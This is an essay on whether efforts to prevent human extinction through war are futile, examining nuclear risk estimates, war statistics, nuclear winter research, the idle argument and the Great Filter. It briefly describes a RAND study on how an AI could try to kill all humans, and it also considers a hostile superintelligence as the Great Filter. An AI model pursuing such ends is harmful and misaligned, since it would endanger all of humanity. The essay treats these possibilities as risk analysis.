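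Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, made the same calculation for nuclear war. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes him as saying that if the probability is 1 per cent this year, and people cut it each year to 80 per cent of what it was the year before, the probability for all time is 5 per cent. The article objects to the coin-tossing comparison on the ground that each toss is independent of the others, whereas a crisis can change the odds of the next one. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963, it argues, precisely because it had been so likely in 1962. (The article's own arithmetic needs a correction, since a 1 per cent chance every 40 years builds up to 87 per cent over 8,000 years and not to 99.)

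The 1963 example is a good one, but the lack of independence does not by itself defeat Hellman's argument. A hazard rate is already conditional on whatever has happened so far, so the yearly chances of survival multiply whether or not the years influence one another. The argument depends on whether that influence keeps lowering the hazard.

In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the 1980s, Hellman argued that war would still be inevitable if the world cut its warheads from 50,000 to 25,000, or even abolished them, because people would still know how to build them. He is right about any single cut after which the risk stays constant. To escape his conclusion, people must either keep reducing the risk or remove its source. He favoured removing the source, and added to his 1985 model a third condition, a world beyond war, from which there would also be no return. He meant his proof of inevitability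 to frighten people into action, and he wanted to dispel the illusion that an individual cannot make a difference.

His argument therefore supports fatalism only if we are certain that no such world will ever exist. Someone who gives such a world even a one-in-five chance of arriving in time cannot consistently regard extinction by war as certain. Even if extinction is certain, it may be very far off. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, extinction is certain eventually, but it takes a million years on average.

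### Snow's deadline and Hellman's estimates

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, argued that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He presented two courses. Governments could accept limits on nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing, and run some risk by doing so. Without an agreement, the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have bombs within six years at most, and some bombs would go off within ten. Snow called the result of this second course a certainty.

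Ten years passed without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident, and there has been none since Nagasaki. But the world did not quite follow either of Snow's courses. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, the Soviet arsenal grew rapidly, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years.

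An admirer of Snow can say that the treaty helped to avert the disaster, but then policy worked, which contradicts step 4. A critic can say that the arms race went on much as Snow had feared and the bombs still didn't go off. Neither reading helps the fatalist. But Snow's failed prediction does not show that the danger was small. If the risk of an explosion was 5 per cent a year, there was a 60 per cent chance of getting through the decade without one, and even at 10 per cent a year the chance was 35 per cent. Snow argued fairly that an explosion would happen eventually, but he never estimated the yearly risk, so he had no argument that it would happen within ten years.

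Hellman later estimated the annual risk of nuclear war, counting only wars that might begin with a crisis over Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he put the rate of events that could start such a crisis at 6 per cent a year, the chance that one of them becomes a major crisis at 33 per cent, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10 and 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give between 0.2 and 1 per cent a year. Policy could aim to reduce each of the three numbers, and halving them all would cut the result to an eighth.

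In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for a study ordered by Congress, Hellman used a shorter argument to estimate the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent. He reasoned that 10 per cent is almost surely too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years. He thought 0.1 per cent too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before such a war. Unlike his argument against 10 per cent, which uses evidence, this one relies on a sense of what is credible. Hellman says most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled shared that sense, but their agreement does not measure the risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined the historical record with the views of experts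 and forecasters and got about 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts and forecasters may have learned their numbers from one another.

If the annual risk of nuclear war stayed at 1.1 per cent for a century, the chance of a nuclear war in that time would be 67 per cent. That is alarming, but there is no reason to expect the risk to stay constant. Hellman accepts that it varied greatly in the past and peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and he uses a constant rate for the future only because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come. A constant rate is reasonable in a rough estimate for the coming decades, but it cannot support a proof about all future time. Hellman also grants that the engineers' method of risk analysis fits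 the subject awkwardly, because crises vary in seriousness by degree, while a part such as a cooling pump either works or has failed.

His own estimates have changed a great deal. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette with a nuclear-armed gun once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing once a year during the war. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk rises from about 1 per cent a year to about 17. The second figure is probably too high. But if one government's decision to invade its neighbour can multiply the danger by fifteen, other government decisions can presumably reduce it.

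### What survival so far can show

Humanity has survived so far, but Bostrom warns against inferring that it will probably continue to do so, because nobody can observe their own extinction. Even if intelligent life dies out on most planets where it begins, everyone who looks back will find that their own species has survived. On this view, past survival "provides no ground for expecting success in the future". Philosophers disagree about how much such selection effects weaken the evidence from past survival, and Bostrom says that the method for reasoning about them is incomplete.

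The effect is weaker for a nuclear war that does not kill everyone. A war that killed half of humanity would leave billions of people to remember it, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence, though there isn't much of it. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, so two hostile states have had the bomb for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 10 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without one would be about 1 in 3,300. At 1 per cent a year it would be 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would be 93 per cent. The record more or less rules out 10 per cent a year, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only two to one, which is too little to show whether a nuclear war is likely this century.

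### Is war dying out?

There have been few large wars between states since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds, including war, has declined. If the risk of a great war has been falling, the hazard in step 3 may be falling too.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this idea in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and reported the results again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used the Correlates of War data set, which records 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, which means that wars at least ten times as deadly are always rarer by the same factor, only about 3.4 in Clauset's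 fit. Half of the wars killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

Because the sizes of wars vary so widely, long quiet periods can easily occur by luck. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones, but he drew each war's size at random from the real list. The underlying risk never changed in these histories, yet 62 per cent of them had a period at least as long and as peaceful as the years after 1940.

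Clauset also estimated how long the peace must last before luck stops being a good explanation. If large wars continue at the post-1945 rate, it must last about another 100 years, though he gave the science magazine Nautilus a range of 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

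This does not prove that nothing has changed, because a test that needs another century to detect an improvement could easily miss one that has already happened. Clauset says only that he can rule out a dramatic shift. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might settle the question sooner. His data also stop in 2003 and leave out civil wars and civilian deaths.

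The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that he looked for a long-term decline in several measures of war and found none. He calculated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance in the next hundred years of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 per cent of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. However, Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports that, leaving aside the world wars, the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then abruptly fell by more than half.

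Other statisticians do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods designed for data with rare, enormous values, and found shifts in the pattern around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and around 1994. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) modelled all 95 wars, including the smaller ones, and judged 1950 the most likely date for a change for the better. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines the same battle deaths with a measure of attitudes, how often writers used the word "anti-war". This assumes that both series reflect one underlying process, which a sceptic has no reason to accept.

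Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) focuses on a person's risk of dying in battle, which seems to have fallen since 1945. Clauset objects to dividing deaths by population, because the population has grown so much that doing so nearly always makes violence appear to decline. His objection is fair if the question is what causes wars, but the share of humanity that dies is the right measure for extinction, since a war that kills 20 million people is further from killing everyone in a population of 8 billion than in one of 2 billion.

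Still, a decline in typical wars would be weak evidence about extinction, which depends on the very largest wars, for which we have the least data. Clauset's model and its critics' results both leave a real chance of another enormous war, so Step 2 is right that war recurs. But if Fagan and colleagues are right, the danger has both risen and fallen within two centuries, so we shouldn't assume it is fixed.

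### How wars grow, and what fighters hold back

Braumoeller says that chance alone separates a small war from a very large one. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) measured how fighting grew or shrank within wars from 1946 to 2008 by dividing each year's estimated battle deaths by the previous year's. Large wars escalated, and did not become large just by starting violently or lasting a long time. A tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence for wars between states is slight, because only 18 in the data lasted long enough to compare one year with the next.

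If escalation makes wars huge, then leaders' decisions during a war matter, as well as the decision to start one. Braumoeller describes how leaders who do not want to lose escalate through a series of steps, each of which seems reasonable at the time. Clauset is sceptical about how much anyone can do. In a University of Colorado (2018) news release, he accepts that people shape particular wars, but he thinks the international system moderates their effect on long-run patterns. His statistics are compatible with that view but do not establish it, because governments might have been able to avoid individual wars even if the average rate of war was steady.

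The other half of step 2, that fighters use the means they have, is false as a general rule. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other, even when Germany faced total defeat. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them. Hellman lists occasions on which American presidents from Truman to Reagan threatened or considered nuclear use. His list is evidence of both temptation and restraint, because the presidents held back every time.

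The exception is August 1945, when the United States bombed two cities in a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the later restraint, especially between nuclear states. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025, all without using nuclear weapons. But none of those governments was about to be overthrown. Nobody has yet seen what a nuclear state does when an invading army is close to its capital, so a defender of step 2 can still claim that some government will someday use its entire arsenal.

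### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

Even if that day comes, step 3 holds only if the war kills every human being, and Hellman's model does not show that it would. In 1985 he treated global war as a state of no return because good engineering practice allows for the worst when lives are at stake. That is a sensible rule for deciding how careful to be, but assuming the worst is not evidence that it will happen, so his "inevitably to extinction" is unproven.

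Estimates of the probability of extinction have to be based on the physical effects of the weapons, not on Clauset's curve. Extending his power law to 8 billion deaths gives roughly a 2 per cent chance per century, but that number is worthless because the curve describes soldiers killed in battle, there are not 8 billion soldiers, and the data include no war larger than the Second World War.

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how several quantities of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would affect the climate, crops and fisheries, assuming that countries stopped trading food. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between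 India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) found that 150 million tonnes of soot would cut world maize production by about 80 per cent, and that damage to the ozone layer could make the loss somewhat worse.

These would be the worst events in human history, but even the worst case in Xia's study leaves around a billion people alive. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022), who study islands as refuges, concluded that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably go on feeding their people. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) argued that continued trade, rationing and a switch to foods that need little sunlight could prevent most of the famine, although it is optimistic to expect such cooperation just after a nuclear war.

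Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) modelled the fires after a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Defenders of the larger estimates replied that the team had chosen a target area with too little to burn. A review by the US National Academies (2025) found large gaps in knowledge about how cities would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The effects could therefore be milder or more severe than estimated, but few of the published models predict that nearly everyone would die.

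In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon (2025) asked what it would take for an AI to kill all humans. They concluded that even using all the world's nuclear weapons for this purpose would most likely not be enough. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. An engineered disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease, and they thought that enormous quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. But they judged that either would take deliberate, sustained effort.

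So step 3 cannot simply assume that a nuclear war would cause extinction. The fatalist's best reply is that future arsenals could be more dangerous than today's. Bostrom notes that future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and that in 2002 the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained. Weapons not yet invented could be worse than nuclear ones, and a few hundred thousand survivors might die out later from causes they could once have managed. These possibilities are why extinction by war deserves a probability above zero, but they do not make it the expected result of a war, let alone the inevitable one.

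### Has policy changed the danger?

Despite everything said so far, step 4 would still hold if no one could influence the danger, whatever its size. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented evidence that people can. At first, most of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles, with an invasion to follow. Neither they nor Kennedy knew that the Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. He and his advisers had also agreed to attack any site that shot down an American reconnaissance plane, but when one did on 27 October, he held back, to the fury of his generals. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman quotes George Ball, one of the advisers, as saying they later agreed unanimously that a decision in the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been wrong.

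Luck also played a part. On the same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman cites a crew member's account that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready before others persuaded him to back down. Participants disagreed about how likely war had been. Kennedy put the odds between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in 100. The decision to wait lowered the risk, as did a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. The following year, the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow so they could communicate faster in the next crisis.

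In March 1963 Kennedy also told reporters that "unless we are successful", there might be 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 there are nine. Many more could have built the bomb, including Germany, Japan, Sweden and South Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave them inspections and some assurance about their neighbours, and American promises of protection gave them less reason to build their own. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. Nobody can say how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaty, and some governments might have abstained anyway because of the cost. But the spread mostly stopped, even though a fatalist in 1963 would have had good reason to think it unstoppable.

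The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 12,200 in January 2025, of which some 9,600 were in military stockpiles for possible use. Treaties accounted for part of the fall and the end of the Cold War for much of the rest. Fewer warheads would mean less soot and more survivors in a nuclear war, but they would not necessarily make war less likely, since two states can go to war by accident as easily with a thousand warheads each as with ten thousand.

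The trend is now reversing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. SIPRI's 2025 yearbook reported that nearly all the nuclear states were modernising their arsenals, that China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year, and that new deployments might soon outpace the dismantling of old weapons. These developments do not support the hope that the hazard will halve on a regular schedule. But they are not evidence for step 4 either, because governments made the treaties and then let them lapse. If the danger grows when governments abandon a policy, then policy affects the danger.

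Experts on nuclear risk think policy could still do a good deal to reduce it. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records of accuracy how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median forecaster 1 per cent. The experts cut their estimate by about half when asked to suppose that governments had adopted six policies, including a more secure crisis communications network and thorough reviews by each nuclear state of its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. These estimates can't be checked against a record of past nuclear catastrophes, and the fivefold gap between the two groups shows how uncertain they are. They also concern a disaster far smaller than extinction. But someone who holds step 4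 has to argue that these policies would achieve nothing, and the recurrence of war is not enough evidence for that.

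## Does a predicted outcome make effort pointless?

A fatalist can also defend step 4 without looking at any policy, by arguing that if humanity is going to die out, then it will, whatever people do. Philosophers have discussed this kind of argument for more than two thousand years. It fails, and the reason gives us a test for whether an effort is futile.

### The idle argument

Cicero described the argument in *On Fate* (44 BC), which Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. If you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the "idle argument" because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as the statement that you will recover has been either true or false from all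 eternity. Denying that fate exists is therefore not enough to refute it.

The philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) reports in *Bringing About the Past* that the same argument was popular in London during the German bombing. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb will kill him or it won't. If it will, his precautions won't work, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so he may as well stay where he is. If we substitute humanity for the man and a nuclear war for the bomb, the same reasoning can be used to defend step 4.

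The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the idle argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, that is a simple fact, and he will die that day whatever he does. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that is a complex fact, because Laius must also be fated to sleep with a woman. Similarly, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent, so if he is fated to wrestle, he is fated to have one. Chrysippus thought recovering from an illness could also be a complex fact, with calling the doctor as much fated as getting well.

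Extinction through war resembles the wrestling match, since a war happens only if people start it and fight it. If such a war is fated, their decisions are fated too, and it is false that the war would come whatever they decided. A fatalist needs extinction to be like the death of Socrates, which requires the further premise that the outcome is the same whatever people do. The idle argument assumes this premise without stating it, and the fact that something is going to happen doesn't support it.

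Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. This is an early version of the problem of free will, which philosophers still debate. But we can reject the futility argument without settling that problem. Even if earlier causes determine whether two governments will disarm, their disarmament can still prevent a war, just as a medicine can cure a patient who was always going to take it.

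Dummett traced the mistake to how the argument uses the word "if". Suppose Anna goes to the shelter and survives, while a bomb destroys her empty house. In a weak sense of "if", the sentence "if Anna stays at home, she will survive" is true simply because she survives. But "if Anna stays at home, she will die" is also true in this sense, because a weak "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, and Anna does not stay at home. So the sentence about surviving cannot prove that the shelter was unnecessary. In the stronger, more familiar sense, an "if" sentence is about what would have happened to Anna at home. She would have died, and her survival in the shelter does not imply otherwise.

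The idle argument also conflicts with the rest of the futility argument. If no action can affect whether humanity survives, then building hydrogen bombs doesn't endanger humanity and dismantling them doesn't protect it. But steps 1 to 3 depend on the claim that weapons and wars create the danger. The fatalist can avoid the contradiction by saying that people's actions do cause extinction, but that every course of action available to them leads to it. This position is coherent, and step 4 requires it, but it is a claim about how the world works, which logic alone cannot establish.

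### A test for futility

Effort to prevent extinction can make a difference without guaranteeing success if extinction is less likely with the effort than without it. Dummett makes a similar point with the example of a tribal chief who dances to make his young men brave on a lion hunt. To have a motive for dancing, the chief only needs grounds to believe that the dance makes bravery more likely, even if it doesn't work every time.

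The test separates pessimism from futility, as four invented cases show.

| Risk of extinction without the effort | Risk with the effort | Is the outlook bad? | Is the effort futile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 89% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 0.5% | No | No |

Someone who moves from "we will probably die out" to "there is no point in trying" confuses a case where effort lowers the risk of extinction from 90 to 89 per cent with one where it leaves the risk at 90 per cent. The reduction is small, but it raises the chance of survival from 10 to 11 per cent. An optimist can also think effort is futile, for example because they believe the only serious danger is some rare event in space that nobody could prevent.

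To judge whether an effort helps, we have to compare the same situation with and without it. People who call a doctor are more likely to die within the week than people who don't, because most of them are ill, but calling may still improve their chances. Similarly, governments tend to negotiate about weapons when war seems close, so wars might often follow negotiations even if every negotiation made war less likely.

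A forecast of extinction usually combines the two probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt a serious policy of prevention. She puts the risk of extinction at 70 per cent if they do and 95 per cent if they don't. Her overall forecast is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 95, which is 90 per cent, even though she thinks the policy would lower the risk by 25 percentage points. Her forecast is so high mainly because she doubts that governments will try. Many gloomy predictions about arms races seem to be of this kind, and it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that trying doesn't work.

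Only a forecast of exactly 100 per cent would imply that the policy must fail. If there is some chance that governments will adopt the policy, the forecast is an average of the risk with it and the risk without it, and that average can be 100 per cent only if both risks are. Justifying the forecast therefore requires first showing that the policy would fail, so the forecast cannot be the evidence for its failure.

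Step 5, that an effort which cannot change the outcome is not worth making, is false if "the outcome" means only that humanity eventually dies out. Every patient eventually dies, but people still have good reasons to call a doctor, because they want to live longer or with less pain. If "the outcome" also includes the years before extinction, step 4 is much harder to believe.

### "I can't" and "we can't"

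The result of the test depends on who is making the effort. Suppose that all nine nuclear states acting together could halve the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, while one of them acting alone could reduce it only to 19. A private citizen might be unable to change it measurably. It would therefore be a mistake for her to infer from her own powerlessness that nobody can do anything. Einstein avoided this mistake, since he called the individual powerless in the same years that he was proposing a world government.

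The citizen can fairly reply that she does not control nine governments, and that what they could do together is no use to her if they won't do it. From her position, their unwillingness is a fact outside her control. But the governments cannot cite their own unwillingness as proof that the policy is unavailable. In step 4, "no available policy" might mean that no policy would work, or that no policy will be popular enough for governments to adopt it. The second reading makes step 4 easier to believe, but it supports only the conclusion that governments will fail, and leaves open whether people should try to change the governments' minds.

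Whether the citizen should try depends on how likely she is to change the outcome. Suppose a campaign would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if it succeeded, and her joining raises its chance of success by one in a million. She then lowers the risk by one in ten million, which in a population of eight billion is equivalent to preventing 800 deaths on average. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for most people and campaigns. It could be much lower, or even negative if the campaign backfires. But a very small chance of making a difference is still more than zero, and some people have a much larger one, as Kennedy and the officers on the Soviet submarine did in October 1962.

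### The Great Filter

The strongest case for "whatever anyone does" comes from astronomy. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, starts from the observation that nothing in the sky looks as if intelligent beings have rearranged it. He lists the stages on the way from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space:

- a suitable star system
- molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
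- simple cells
- complex cells
- sexual reproduction
- many-celled organisms
- animals with big brains that use tools
- humanity's present stage
- expansion into space

The universe contains an enormous number of stars, but none seems to have produced a civilisation that completed every step on the list. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter and asks how much of it humanity has already passed.

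Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, argues that if alien civilisations exist, lack of time is unlikely to explain why they haven't got here. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, or perhaps twenty million at a hundredth of the speed of light, and many planets are billions of years older than Earth. Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, a single one that did not would fill the galaxy.

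If the improbable step lies in the past, humanity has been very lucky and the silence is not a bad sign for the future. If it lies ahead, almost every civilisation that reached our stage has failed, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that we will be luckier. Even a small part of the filter ahead of us would make the outlook terrible. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, takes the number of stars to be over 10²⁰, so the filter must stop all but one in 10²⁰, or twenty factors of ten. If only a tenth of that, two factors of ten, lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever spreading through space.

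This gives the fatalist a large number of other civilisations to reason from, which the history of human wars cannot provide. Presumably many of them understood the danger, and some had treaties, safety research and philosophers who warned of it. If nearly all of them failed anyway, such efforts do not seem to work.

Carl Shulman's *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) develops this thought with a story from the philosophical literature. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was always in Aleppo. Death had taken the man's reaction into account. Likewise, if almost no civilisation survives, then almost none adopts a strategy that works, so humanity's adoption of a strategy is strong evidence that the strategy will fail. To expect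 success, people would need to be confident that they were doing something very unusual. Knowing about the Great Filter wouldn't be unusual enough, since many other civilisations would have worked it out too.

Shulman adds, however, that a strategy "might improve our chances even though we would remain almost certain to fail". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million civilisations reach our stage and half of them adopt strict controls on dangerous weapons. Of those with controls, 1,500 survive, compared with 500 of those without. The controls triple the chance of survival, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, even though 99.7 per cent of the civilisations that adopt them still die out. An observer who looked only at the civilisations with controls would wrongly conclude that controls are useless.

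The filter also counts at least as heavily against giving up, because almost all civilisations that gave up must have failed too. The comparison with Death in Damascus fails here. Death knows where the man will go and waits for him there, so every choice has the same result, but nobody is waiting for humanity in this way. Adopting a common strategy may be evidence that the strategy is poor, but refusing to adopt it doesn't make it any better. Hanson thought that a warning of this kind could improve our chances. He suggested more care with ecosystems and dangerous physics experiments, and sealed refuges where some people could survive a disaster.

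#### What could the filter be?

Bostrom points out that a danger could explain the silence only if it destroyed virtually all civilisations, not just most of them. This rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes, since some civilisations would escape by luck. It also rules out any collapse from which people recover, because even a thousand delays of a thousand years each would hardly matter on a planet with billions of years to spare. A nuclear war that left survivors would therefore be a poor candidate for the filter unless they died out or never rebuilt. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is some technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers.

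A hostile superintelligence may not fit this description, because if it killed its makers and then spread through space in search of resources, astronomers would be as likely to see it as to see its makers. The silence is therefore weak evidence that AI is the filter, though it doesn't show that AI is safe.

The filter argument is also about expansion, and only indirectly about extinction. A civilisation that stayed on one planet for a billion years might look the same to us as a dead one. Bostrom and Hanson give good reasons to doubt that every civilisation would choose to stay, but if travel between the stars were practically impossible, they would have no choice, and we would see no sign of them even if none had died out.

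#### Does the silence show that the filter lies ahead?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any sign of it. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that this absence should not surprise anyone. They illustrate their argument with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars. Suppose nine conditions must all be met for a civilisation to arise near a star, and our best estimate of the probability of each is one in ten. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in a billion per star, so we should expect about 100 civilisations in the galaxy. The chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

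The paradox came from treating rough guesses as exact. Suppose instead that we don't know the nine probabilities, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each still averages one in ten, but when Sandberg and colleagues simulated this, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of runs, because several of the nine numbers may be very low.

They then did the same with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable. Scientists know the rate of star formation to within about a factor of ten, but nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that reasonable estimates span at least 200 factors of ten. Before taking the silence into account, they get a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38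 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations they include.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that our failure to detect alien civilisations provides "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct. It lowers their middle estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers their middle estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. It is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and gives little support to the argument that trying to prevent extinction is futile.

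They acknowledge that their result depends on the early steps being far more uncertain than the later ones. It would no longer hold if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation ever becomes detectable were also wildly uncertain. A fatalist may object that the second condition is already met, since nobody knows what future technologies will do. The model also assumes that detectable civilisations last at least 100 years, which limits how far the silence can lower the estimate of their lifetime. I think this objection has some force, but it only shows that the future is uncertain, which isn't evidence of doom.

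Some independent evidence suggests that the hard steps are behind us. Complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones and, as far as anyone knows, did so only once, which is why Bostrom considers this step a good candidate for a hard one. Life appeared fairly early in Earth's history, but Hanson argues that this doesn't show its origin was easy. He imagines someone who has an hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. This person will nearly always fail, but in the rare successes will spend about a quarter of an hour on each of the two hardest locks, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Anyone who looks back on a success will find that the hard steps took similar amounts of time, so the time life took to appear doesn't reveal how unlikely it was.

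On the other side, *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* argues that our own existence favours a late filter. It relies on the self-indication assumption, under which we should consider a possible world more likely the more observers it contains. Many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes late than if it comes early. In the essay's simplified example, three positions for the filter start out equally likely, and the assumption makes the one ahead of us three times as likely as either of the others. With realistic numbers of planets, the effect is overwhelming. But many philosophers reject the assumption because it favours theories with huge populations before anyone has looked for evidence of them.

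New discoveries could change estimates of humanity's chances. Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless, because life that began there independently would suggest that life starts easily and that the filter therefore comes later. More complex Martian life would be worse news. Even then, people would learn that their chances were poor, but not that they had no influence over them.

### Treating catastrophe as fate in order to prevent it

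The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposes using fatalism to prevent disasters. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "for an enlightened doomsaying"), he argues that people often know a disaster is coming without really believing it, because until it happens it seems to be only one possibility among many. He therefore recommends treating the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and acting so that it doesn't occur. He retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah dresses in mourning for people who haven't died yet. This frightens his neighbours, and one of them comes to help build the ark so that the prophecy will become false.

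Taken literally, the proposal looks incoherent. Dummett observes that nobody can consistently believe both that he can predict an event won't happen and that he can do something to bring it about. The same applies to preventing an event that one is certain will happen. If Noah's neighbour is sure that everyone outside the ark will drown and that nobody can change this, he has no reason to help with the building. He would have a reason only if he thought his work would help, and then he would not be sure that everyone outside was doomed.

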